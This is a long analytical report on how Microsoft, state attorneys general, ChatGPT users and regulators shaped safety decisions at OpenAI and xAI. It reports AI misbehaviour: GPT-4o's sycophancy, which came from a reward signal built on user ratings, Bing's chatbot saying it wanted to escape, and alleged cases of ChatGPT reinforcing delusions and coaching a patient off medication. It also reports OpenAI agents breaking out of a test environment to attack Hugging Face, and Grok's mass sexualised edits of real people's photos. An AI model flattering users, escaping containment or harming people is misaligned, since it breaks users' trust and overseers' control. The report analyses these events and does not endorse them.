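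The dispute is over whether members of the public used GPT-4 before the board approved it. In November 2022 Microsoft was testing a Bing chatbot that called itself Sydney, and some of its users were in India. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that this early version already had problems like those that made headlines in February 2023.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that he had heard Microsoft ran the Indian test without the safety board's approval (the NZ Herald republished the article). He also said the board learned of the test from reports of Bing's strange behaviour and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this and said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

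The complaints from India don't show whether the test used GPT-4, because weaker chatbots also behave strangely. But later reporting supports Kokotajlo. *The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the test used GPT-4, that OpenAI had advised against it, and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation and adds that Microsoft later confirmed the GPT-4 test. If Microsoft did confirm it, Shaw's denial was wrong about the model, though the confirmation doesn't establish who at OpenAI knew.

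OpenAI's directors weren't getting reliable information about these reviews either. In the winter of 2022 Altman told them that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal*. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Toner said the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, as Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom.

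Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name in March. Bing already ran on GPT-4, according to Microsoft (2023), so the public first used OpenAI's most capable model through Microsoft's product. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, Bing's chatbot said that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine (Fortune, 2023).

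Microsoft soon limited users to five inputs per chat and 50 messages a day, because the chatbot went wrong in long conversations. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service* reported both the limits and a claim that OpenAI had warned Microsoft beforehand. Nothing published suggests the safety board asked for the limits. Microsoft appears to have imposed them after a week of bad results and bad publicity.

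If the reports are right, OpenAI wanted to wait and Microsoft did not. OpenAI could object, but it had few ways to insist. The Lokmat Times reported that some Microsoft teams had access to the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI was also negotiating the $10 billion investment during the Indian test, and a serious quarrel would have put at risk the money and computing it needed for its next models.

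### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and Microsoft had no seat on it. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, pointed out that this left the company's biggest investor without a say. Emails, text messages and testimony have since made it possible to follow most of what happened in November 2023:

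- Friday 17 November: At noon in California the board told Altman that he was out. Murati, its choice as interim chief executive, had warned Nadella and Scott only 10 to 15 minutes earlier. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his board seat and resigned within hours. The head of research and several other researchers also resigned.
- Saturday 18 November: Nadella texted Altman that he had an idea. By evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could support whatever Altman did next.
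- Sunday 19 November: Emmett Shear, co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, replaced Murati. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.
- Monday 20 November: OpenAI's employees were signing a letter that threatened mass resignation unless the board stepped down and reinstated Altman. In the end 745 of 770 signed, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026). Nadella called for changes in OpenAI's governance and remarked that "surprises are bad", as Jones (2023) reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*.
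- Tuesday 21 November: Altman and Microsoft's executives exchanged messages about who should sit on a new board. That night OpenAI announced his return.
- Wednesday 22 November: Altman was back as chief executive, facing an internal investigation. Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley had left the board.

Other investors also had a stake in the outcome. An $86 billion deal with the investment firm Thrive Capital was pending, as was a chance for employees to sell their shares. gentic.news, summarising *The New Yorker*, lists both among the pressures that trapped the board. They gave staff a financial reason to want Altman back, besides any loyalty to him.

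The board said publicly only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and did not cite a specific safety dispute. Safety was part of the background, since the directors had received inaccurate information about safety reviews and had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that the Indian test was one of the red flags that led to the dismissal. But Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, testified that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The affair was not a case of an investor overruling a board that was trying to stop a dangerous model.

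Microsoft's offer of jobs probably wasn't necessary to bring Altman back. Employees were threatening to leave before they had the offer. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of them had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. Nadella later testified that he had feared a mass departure, and that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to join Microsoft's competitors. Scott's email is better evidence than this testimony, because Scott wrote it during the crisis, whereas Nadella was speaking as the head of a company on trial and had a reason to play down its part.

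Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff did make it much cheaper for them to carry out their threat to resign. Someone who resigns in protest normally gives up unvested shares, but Microsoft put the cost of taking on the team at about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and equity. That comes to roughly $32 million for each of OpenAI's 770 employees. The offer also made it hard for the board to wait for tempers to cool. Without it, some of the 745 employees who signed the threat might not have done so, and the board might have held out for longer or obtained better terms. This estimate would change if a director's note from the time gave the offer as the reason the board gave in.

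Microsoft's effect on the choice of new directors is easier to trace. In an unredacted version of Tuesday's messages obtained by GeekWire, Scott gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella objected to both Greene and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, and testified that he did so because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither was on the new board. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board later.

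Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. The economist Larry Summers became a director even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought him too risky. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem.

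### The October 2025 agreement

According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, the events of November 2023 set off OpenAI's effort to restructure. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that opposed the plan, noted that the nonprofit would have become a separate philanthropic body with no explicit role in AI safety.

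Microsoft could block this plan under its 2019 approval rights. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI, but also that the conversion needed its consent. OpenAI was under time pressure because a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the conversion by the end of 2025. The companies bargained partly over price. Microsoft's bankers valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's bankers valued it at $353 billion. The agreement gave Microsoft a 32.5 percent stake, which new investment diluted to about 27 percent.

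Microsoft (2025) valued that stake at about $135 billion and set out the other terms. Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the announcement did not define. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if AGI arrived. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, it had to stay within limits on computing power, though these were far larger than the systems then used to train leading models.

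The agreement also changed who decides whether AGI has arrived. Under the earlier terms, OpenAI's board could declare it, which would have cut Microsoft off from future models. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any such claim, though it had no duty to judge whether a model was safe. The two companies set up the panel jointly, according to Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation*. The change reduced the nonprofit directors' power to end their largest investor's access, as well as the commercial incentive the old clause had given OpenAI to declare AGI early.

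Two public officials could also stand in the way. A state's attorney general is its chief legal officer and oversees charities there. OpenAI is registered in Delaware and based in California, so it needed both states' attorneys general not to object. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) list the conditions they obtained:

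- The nonprofit appoints the new company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers.
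- Within a year, one more director must serve on the nonprofit's board only.
- The company must publish a report every year on its progress towards the mission, and California's attorney general gets regular meetings and 21 days' notice of major changes in control.

The attorneys general changed the structure. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, and dropped that idea after they intervened. The Delaware department has an interest in claiming credit, but OpenAI signed the California memorandum, which makes that state's attorney general's decision not to object depend on these promises. Musk's lawsuit and the public campaign against the conversion added pressure in the same direction, so they may also have helped keep the nonprofit in control, but they do not explain the detailed duties owed to the two offices.

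The committee already had the power to halt a release before the restructuring. The California memorandum says that the committee "has and will continue to have" this power, and traces the committee's authority to a board decision of September 2024. The attorneys general kept the power inside the nonprofit and made it harder to remove.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony in Musk's case is partial evidence against Weissman's view. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He did not publicly give the reasons. The committee also had its powers before the restructuring, so the delays can't simply be credited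 to the attorneys general.

Not For Private Gain (2026) cited this testimony but still raised concerns. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The group could not establish whether the committee had known of earlier failures to contain the agents. It also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and by September OpenAI had not named the second nonprofit-only director.

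Microsoft and OpenAI amended their own agreement again on 27 April 2026. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced:

- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud, although they normally appear on Azure first and Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner.
- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI goes on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever its technical progress. Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI.

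The share is 20 percent, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and GeekWire cited a report that the cap is $38 billion. In February the companies had said that they had not changed how they would decide whether AGI had arrived. Willison (2026) took the April wording to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. That seems right for the payments and the exclusivity, which no longer depend on AGI. The panel's verdict could still affect Microsoft's access to research methods, if that part of the 2025 agreement survives.

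### Whether dependence weakened Microsoft's leverage

Microsoft's behaviour fits Frooman's model fairly well. In 2017, when it could easily do without OpenAI, it refused to provide the 10,000 servers. By the time of the large investments, it was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", as Nadella testified, because it had diverted scarce computing from its own AI teams. In November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs and gave its opinion of possible directors, but the public record contains no threat to withhold computing.

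Microsoft's refusal in 2017 changed very little because OpenAI went to Google. Microsoft had far more influence in 2023 and 2025, even though it depended heavily on OpenAI by then. That dependence made a threat to withdraw less believable, but Microsoft had other sources of influence. It had contractual rights, and in 2023 OpenAI could not get computing elsewhere at the scale it needed. In 2025 Microsoft's consent mattered a great deal because the SoftBank money depended on it.

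Microsoft's leverage shrank as OpenAI found alternatives. OpenAI signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon's cloud business six days after its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft closed. Amazon later planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft signalled that it might dispute that arrangement but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), and in April 2026 it gave up exclusivity. Microsoft may have held back partly because it owned a large stake in OpenAI and expected another $250 billion of orders from it. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI could now buy computing elsewhere, and the available evidence doesn't distinguish between the two.

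Dependence seems to have had a clearer effect on what Microsoft asked for. Microsoft wanted revenue, continued access to the models, and a stable OpenAI that its rivals could not capture. There is no public evidence that it used its control of computing to demand more caution in any of these three decisions, though it might have done so privately.

### Case records

**The early use of GPT-4 in Bing**

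- **Decision:** Members of the public used GPT-4 through Bing, reportedly in India in late 2022 and then more widely from February 2023, before OpenAI released it in March.
- **What the actor wanted:** Microsoft wanted to get a new search product to users quickly.
- **Lever:** Its licence and access to the model, together with OpenAI's need for its money and computing.
- **Direction:** Harm became somewhat more likely, because people used the model with fewer checks. Microsoft's later limits on chat length reduced the risk.
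- **Likely outcome without it:** The public would probably have first used GPT-4 in March 2023, after more testing.
- **Strength of evidence:** Moderate. Microsoft confirmed that the February product ran on GPT-4, but the accounts of the missing approval are second-hand, and OpenAI might have agreed to an early launch anyway.

**The return of Sam Altman**

- **Decision:** OpenAI's board reinstated Altman in November 2023 and most of its members left.
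- **What the actor wanted:** Microsoft wanted to keep OpenAI's staff and technology away from its competitors, and to have a steadier board.
- **Lever:** An offer to employ the staff, and its standing as the largest investor.
- **Direction:** No clear effect on the safety of any model. The outcome removed two directors who had questioned OpenAI's safety reviews, and it showed that the board could not easily dismiss the chief executive.
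- **Likely outcome without it:** Altman would probably have returned because of the staff's threat to resign, perhaps later and with a different board.
- **Strength of evidence:** Weak that the offer was necessary to his return. Moderate that Microsoft affected the choice of new directors.

**The 2025 restructuring**

- **Decision:** OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025 under the nonprofit's control, with a safety committee that can halt releases.
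- **What the actors wanted:** The attorneys general wanted OpenAI's safety mission to come before profit. Microsoft wanted a large stake and lasting rights to the models.
- **Lever:** The attorneys general could go to court to oppose the conversion, and Microsoft could withhold its consent.
- **Direction:** The attorneys general's conditions made harm less likely than under OpenAI's first proposal, provided that the committee uses its powers. Microsoft's terms had no clear effect on safety.
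- **Likely outcome without them:** Without the attorneys general, the nonprofit would probably have become a separate charity with no say over releases. Without Microsoft's demands, the conversion would have gone ahead on terms that favoured other shareholders.
- **Strength of evidence:** Strong that the attorneys general obtained the written conditions. Moderate that they were decisive in keeping the nonprofit in control, since the lawsuit and the public campaign pressed for the same thing.

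## ChatGPT users and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

A single ChatGPT user has none of Microsoft's leverage over OpenAI, but users as a group can change a model through their ratings of its answers, which OpenAI partly trains its models on, and by protesting in public or cancelling their subscriptions. Both kinds of pressure affected GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other since the original.

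### How users' ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, sometimes by exploiting quirks in the people who rate a model's answers.

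Within days, OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which blamed the episode on too much attention to short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with the technical details, and disclosed that some of the company's testers had had doubts before the release.

OpenAI trains a base model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model answers a prompt, OpenAI scores the answer with a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

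A simplified example with invented figures shows how an extra signal can change a model's behaviour. Suppose OpenAI combines one main signal with the users' ratings, and gives the ratings a weight of *w*:

score = (1 − *w*) × main signal + *w* × user ratings

A candid answer gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 from users. A flattering answer gets 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight of user ratings (*w*) | Score of the candid answer | Score of the flattering answer |
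|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Once *w* passes 0.375, training favours flattery, although nobody has changed their opinion of either answer.

OpenAI's early assessment was that something similar had happened. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed together they had weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift.

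Users' approval then helped get the update released. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The update also did well on OpenAI's standard tests, though none of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. A trial that measures whether people like a model is poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because people enjoy it, at least for the first few conversations.

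Users also helped to end the episode. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users who complained had seen how the model behaved over several days, rather than judging a single answer with a thumbs-up. OpenAI conceded that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

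OpenAI promised to treat sycophancy and similar faults as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight and to let interested users test some updates early.

### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison noted that the older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, with no notice period. According to Wu, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

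The next day Sam Altman and several colleagues took questions on Reddit. TechRadar's *'We hear you'* reported that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest recurring theme, and one user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Another Reddit post, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, accused OpenAI of a bait-and-switch and drew 10,000 upvotes. The poster credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Other users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*.

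Altman gave way that same day, promising to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and to watch usage when deciding how long to keep it. By 12 August all paying users had it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Free users did not get it back (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*, 2025). According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people. He also said that people's attachment to particular models made him uneasy.

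OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI explained that the previous August, subscribers had wanted GPT-4o back because they needed time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people select a friendlier style, and that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2. Users protested again, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) found that OpenAI was determined to go ahead, and it did.

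OpenAI gave the 0.1 percent figure as a share of users in general, but only paying users could select GPT-4o, so the share among people who had the choice must have been higher. Even 0.1 percent is a lot of people, since that share of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in April 2025 would be 500,000.

### Who protested and what they asked for

The protesters gathered on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025, which came from only 381 accounts. Two researchers read all the posts for recurring themes. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Some 6 percent did both, while more than half fit none of the study's ten categories.

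Lai also found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were more likely to use the language of rights: 27.7 percent did, compared with 14.9 percent of other posts. The rate was 51.6 percent among posts that described the change as forced or imposed, but there were only 31 of these. Loss of choice had no clear association with expressions of grief. These are correlations in a small group of vocal people, so they can't show that a gentler transition would have prevented the protest.

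Wu followed the hashtag for longer and collected 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts, in 38 languages, between August 2025 and March 2026. That is almost ten posts per account. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sorted the posts into categories, and 57,419 contained enough text to classify. Of these, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o and 27,560 made a specific demand. A post could contain more than one of each:

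| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts with a reason | Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and an ongoing relationship | 36.7% | OpenAI should explain itself and answer for its decisions | 46.3% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 30.6% | Restore or keep access | 42.1% |
| Users' rights | 29.2% | Stop interfering with the model's behaviour | 20.8% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% | Let users choose their model | 19.8% |

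Only 1.1 percent of the posts that made a demand asked for compensation or a similar remedy. The percentages are provisional because one human coder has so far checked only the classification of reasons, on 200 posts. Agreement was reasonable on single categories and weaker on combinations.

The demand to stop interfering with the model's behaviour directly concerns safety. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. OpenAI presented this as a safety measure, but many #keep4o users saw it as a way of taking GPT-4o from them while they were still paying for it.

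### Help, harm and the lawsuits

According to Wu, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. The company was comparing two of its own products while it wanted people to move to the newer one, so the claim needs independent support. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" went further, calling GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and saying he hoped it would die soon. He later deleted the post.

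By contrast, many users said that GPT-4o had helped them and that losing it harmed them. One user quoted by Lai credited the model with saving them from anxiety and depression. Another called its removal traumatic because they had lost a "digital friend", and a third said that losing it without notice was a huge blow to their creative business. Some had given the model a name and did not believe that the same companion could exist on GPT-5.

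Such testimony is good evidence that some people felt helped and that the sudden loss hurt them. It can't show how often GPT-4o helped or harmed its users, since people it harmed had little reason to post under #keep4o. The lawsuits have the opposite bias because only people who believe ChatGPT caused harm will sue. A person can also feel supported by a model that is harming them, and several families suing OpenAI allege roughly that.

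One such suit concerns Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23. His family sued in Los Angeles on 6 November 2025, alleging that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and death after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). By early February 2026, twelve suits against OpenAI were pending in California's state courts. The plaintiffs' central claim is that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

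The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that the motion to combine the suits described eight of them, including five over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The blog warns that the motion is a partisan document.

Courts have made several orders in these and related cases:

- In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court agreed to coordinate the twelve suits. He stayed them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court found that they raised common questions, as Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explained; Tech Justice Law represents some of the plaintiffs.
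- In April 2026 another San Francisco judge, Harold Kahn, ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account blocked until a hearing on 6 May. His former girlfriend alleged that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her and helped him harass her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).
- A federal suit went ahead alongside a state suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother and himself, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him.

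These orders settled where and how the cases would proceed, or kept an account closed for a few weeks, but none of them decided whether ChatGPT caused the harm.

More suits followed in October 2026, when eight states sued OpenAI over alleged harm to users, including teenagers. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more, including one over the suicide of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy. He died on 22 April 2026, more than two months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). The complaints against OpenAI therefore no longer concern only GPT-4o.

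Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reported that the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, filed a suit over GPT-4o on 27 October. They allege that the model planned her withdrawal from her medication over about 25 days and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. She died on 12 February 2026, the day before the model's retirement. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and noted that the model was no longer in use. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reported that the company had not yet answered in court.

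If the parents' account is right, these conversations took place during the extra six months the protesters had won for GPT-4o. That would count against the August reversal, although another model might have given the same advice.

### Why the protest worked in August and failed in February

The number of posts can't explain the difference in OpenAI's response. Wu found that posting under #keep4o peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, which OpenAI did not reverse.

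In August, ChatGPT users had complaints besides the loss of GPT-4o. The system that chose a model for each question had broken on launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", as Altman put it in a post reproduced by Willison (2025). Subscribers also complained about usage limits and the disappearance of other models. OpenAI could see that customers were cancelling, but it could not yet tell how many would leave over GPT-4o alone. Restoring a model it had switched off a day earlier was an easy way to calm them.

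Altman had made GPT-4o's future depend on usage, and by February OpenAI had six months of data showing that nearly everyone was using newer models. Some had presumably found these good enough, particularly after OpenAI made them warmer, and others may never have changed the default. The remaining users could still cancel their subscriptions, but OpenAI now knew roughly how little revenue it would lose. Those users also couldn't get ChatGPT's GPT-4o service from a rival, and only 2.3 percent of the posts that Wu classified were mainly about alternatives.

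OpenAI also gave 15 days' notice of the retirement, whereas in August it had given none. Many users thought this was too short, and it fell short of the "plenty" of notice Altman had promised. But the notice weakened the complaint that had united people with different grievances in August, that OpenAI had taken away their choice overnight.

The lawsuits may have made OpenAI less willing to keep GPT-4o, but there is little evidence for this. OpenAI's announcement did not mention them, though a company facing claims that a model is dangerous has good reason not to cite danger when it withdraws that model. The withdrawal also looks routine, because GPT-4.1 and o4-mini left ChatGPT on the same day, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1 followed on 11 March. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to software developers, though it removed the version closest to the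 one in ChatGPT on 17 February. Low usage is enough to explain the retirement, but legal risk may also have contributed.

The protest still had some effect after August. OpenAI says it led the company to make later models warmer and more adjustable. In the retirement notice, OpenAI also promised fewer unnecessary refusals and further work on a version of ChatGPT for adults, so users' complaints were pushing it towards looser safeguards as well as a friendlier tone.

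### Case records

**The sycophantic update of April 2025**

- **Decision:** OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings, released the update on 24 and 25 April, and began to reverse it on 28 April.
- **What the actor wanted:** Users wanted answers that they liked. The sycophancy was an unintended effect.
- **Lever:** Their ratings and their approval in a small trial, followed by their feedback after the release.
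- **Direction:** The ratings and the trial made harm more likely. The later feedback made it less likely.
- **Likely outcome without it:** The update would probably have been less sycophantic, and the testers' doubts would have had a better chance of stopping it.
- **Strength of evidence:** Moderate. OpenAI admits both effects, but it is the only source, and it changed several things in the same update.

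**The return of GPT-4o in August 2025**

- **Decision:** OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days of removing it, and kept it in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026.
- **What the actor wanted:** The protesters wanted lasting access to GPT-4o. Many also wanted OpenAI to stop moving sensitive conversations to other models.
- **Lever:** Subscriptions, and bad publicity during the launch of GPT-5.
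- **Direction:** No clear net effect. People kept using a model that OpenAI considered worse for emotional reliance, but those attached to it had more time to adjust.
- **Likely outcome without it:** GPT-4o would have stayed out of ChatGPT from 7 August 2025.
- **Strength of evidence:** Strong. Altman reversed the decision during the protest and gave users' feedback as the reason. The faulty launch of GPT-5 can't explain the reversal by itself, because OpenAI fixed the fault within a day and kept GPT-4o for six months.

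## App stores, regulators and Grok's image editing in January 2026

In the winter of 2025–26, people used the chatbot Grok to alter photographs of women and children. Most of those pictured could not put pressure on the developer by cancelling a subscription, as the ChatGPT users who wanted GPT-4o back could, because other people were using the tool. They depended on regulators, governments and app stores to apply that pressure.

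xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok. In January 2026 xAI also owned the social network X, where Grok has a public account. (SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, now owns xAI.) Anyone on X could reply to a post containing a photograph and ask Grok to put the woman in it in a bikini, and Grok would post the result for all to see. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts that called on Grok for any purpose. Nearly all were replies, and 97.5 percent of those came from somebody other than the author of the original post.

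The press had noticed such requests in May 2025. They surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). X had a commercial reason to let this continue. On 6 January, its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

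### How many of the images were sexualised

Several groups tried to count them:

- **25 December to 1 January:** Bouchaud collected 20,000 of Grok's images and used a Google AI model to classify them. People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, appeared in 53 percent. About 2 percent showed someone who looked 18 or younger, and a manual check of those found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire.
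- **31 December:** Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, estimated one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it watched, as Indicator reported.
- **5 to 6 January:** Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed the Grok account's posts for 24 hours. She found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to TechSpot.
- **31 December to 8 January:** Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked some of the results by hand. They put the share at 41 percent or more, which gives at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.
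- **29 December to 8 January:** The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 as sexualised, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* set out. Scaled up, that is about 3 million.

The last two totals differ mainly because CCDH counted men and children as well as women, and covered two more days. Its definition also included ordinary swimwear. Oh's hourly figure comes to about 160,000 images a day, not far below the newspaper's average of 200,000. The Copyleaks figure is much lower, but it covers only part of the stream at the start of the surge.

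CCDH's best-known figure is its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children, which it extrapolated from 101 in the sample. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The figure is also not a count of illegal images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* pointed out that CCDH did not look at the prompts. CCDH therefore could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures that Grok had generated from scratch.

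### What xAI restricted, and when

The first restriction came on the night of 8 to 9 January, when the Grok account stopped making or editing images for people who did not pay for X. Conger and colleagues date this to 8 January, while *X limits Grok image editing, generation to paying users* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported it at 09:58 London time on 9 January. Both dates may be right, since California is eight hours behind London.

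Despite the paywall, people could still use the Grok tab inside X and the separate Grok app for free, according to MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026). The app does not publish the images it makes, so the change mostly moved them out of public view, as TechSpot observed.

On 14 January X announced a second set of measures:

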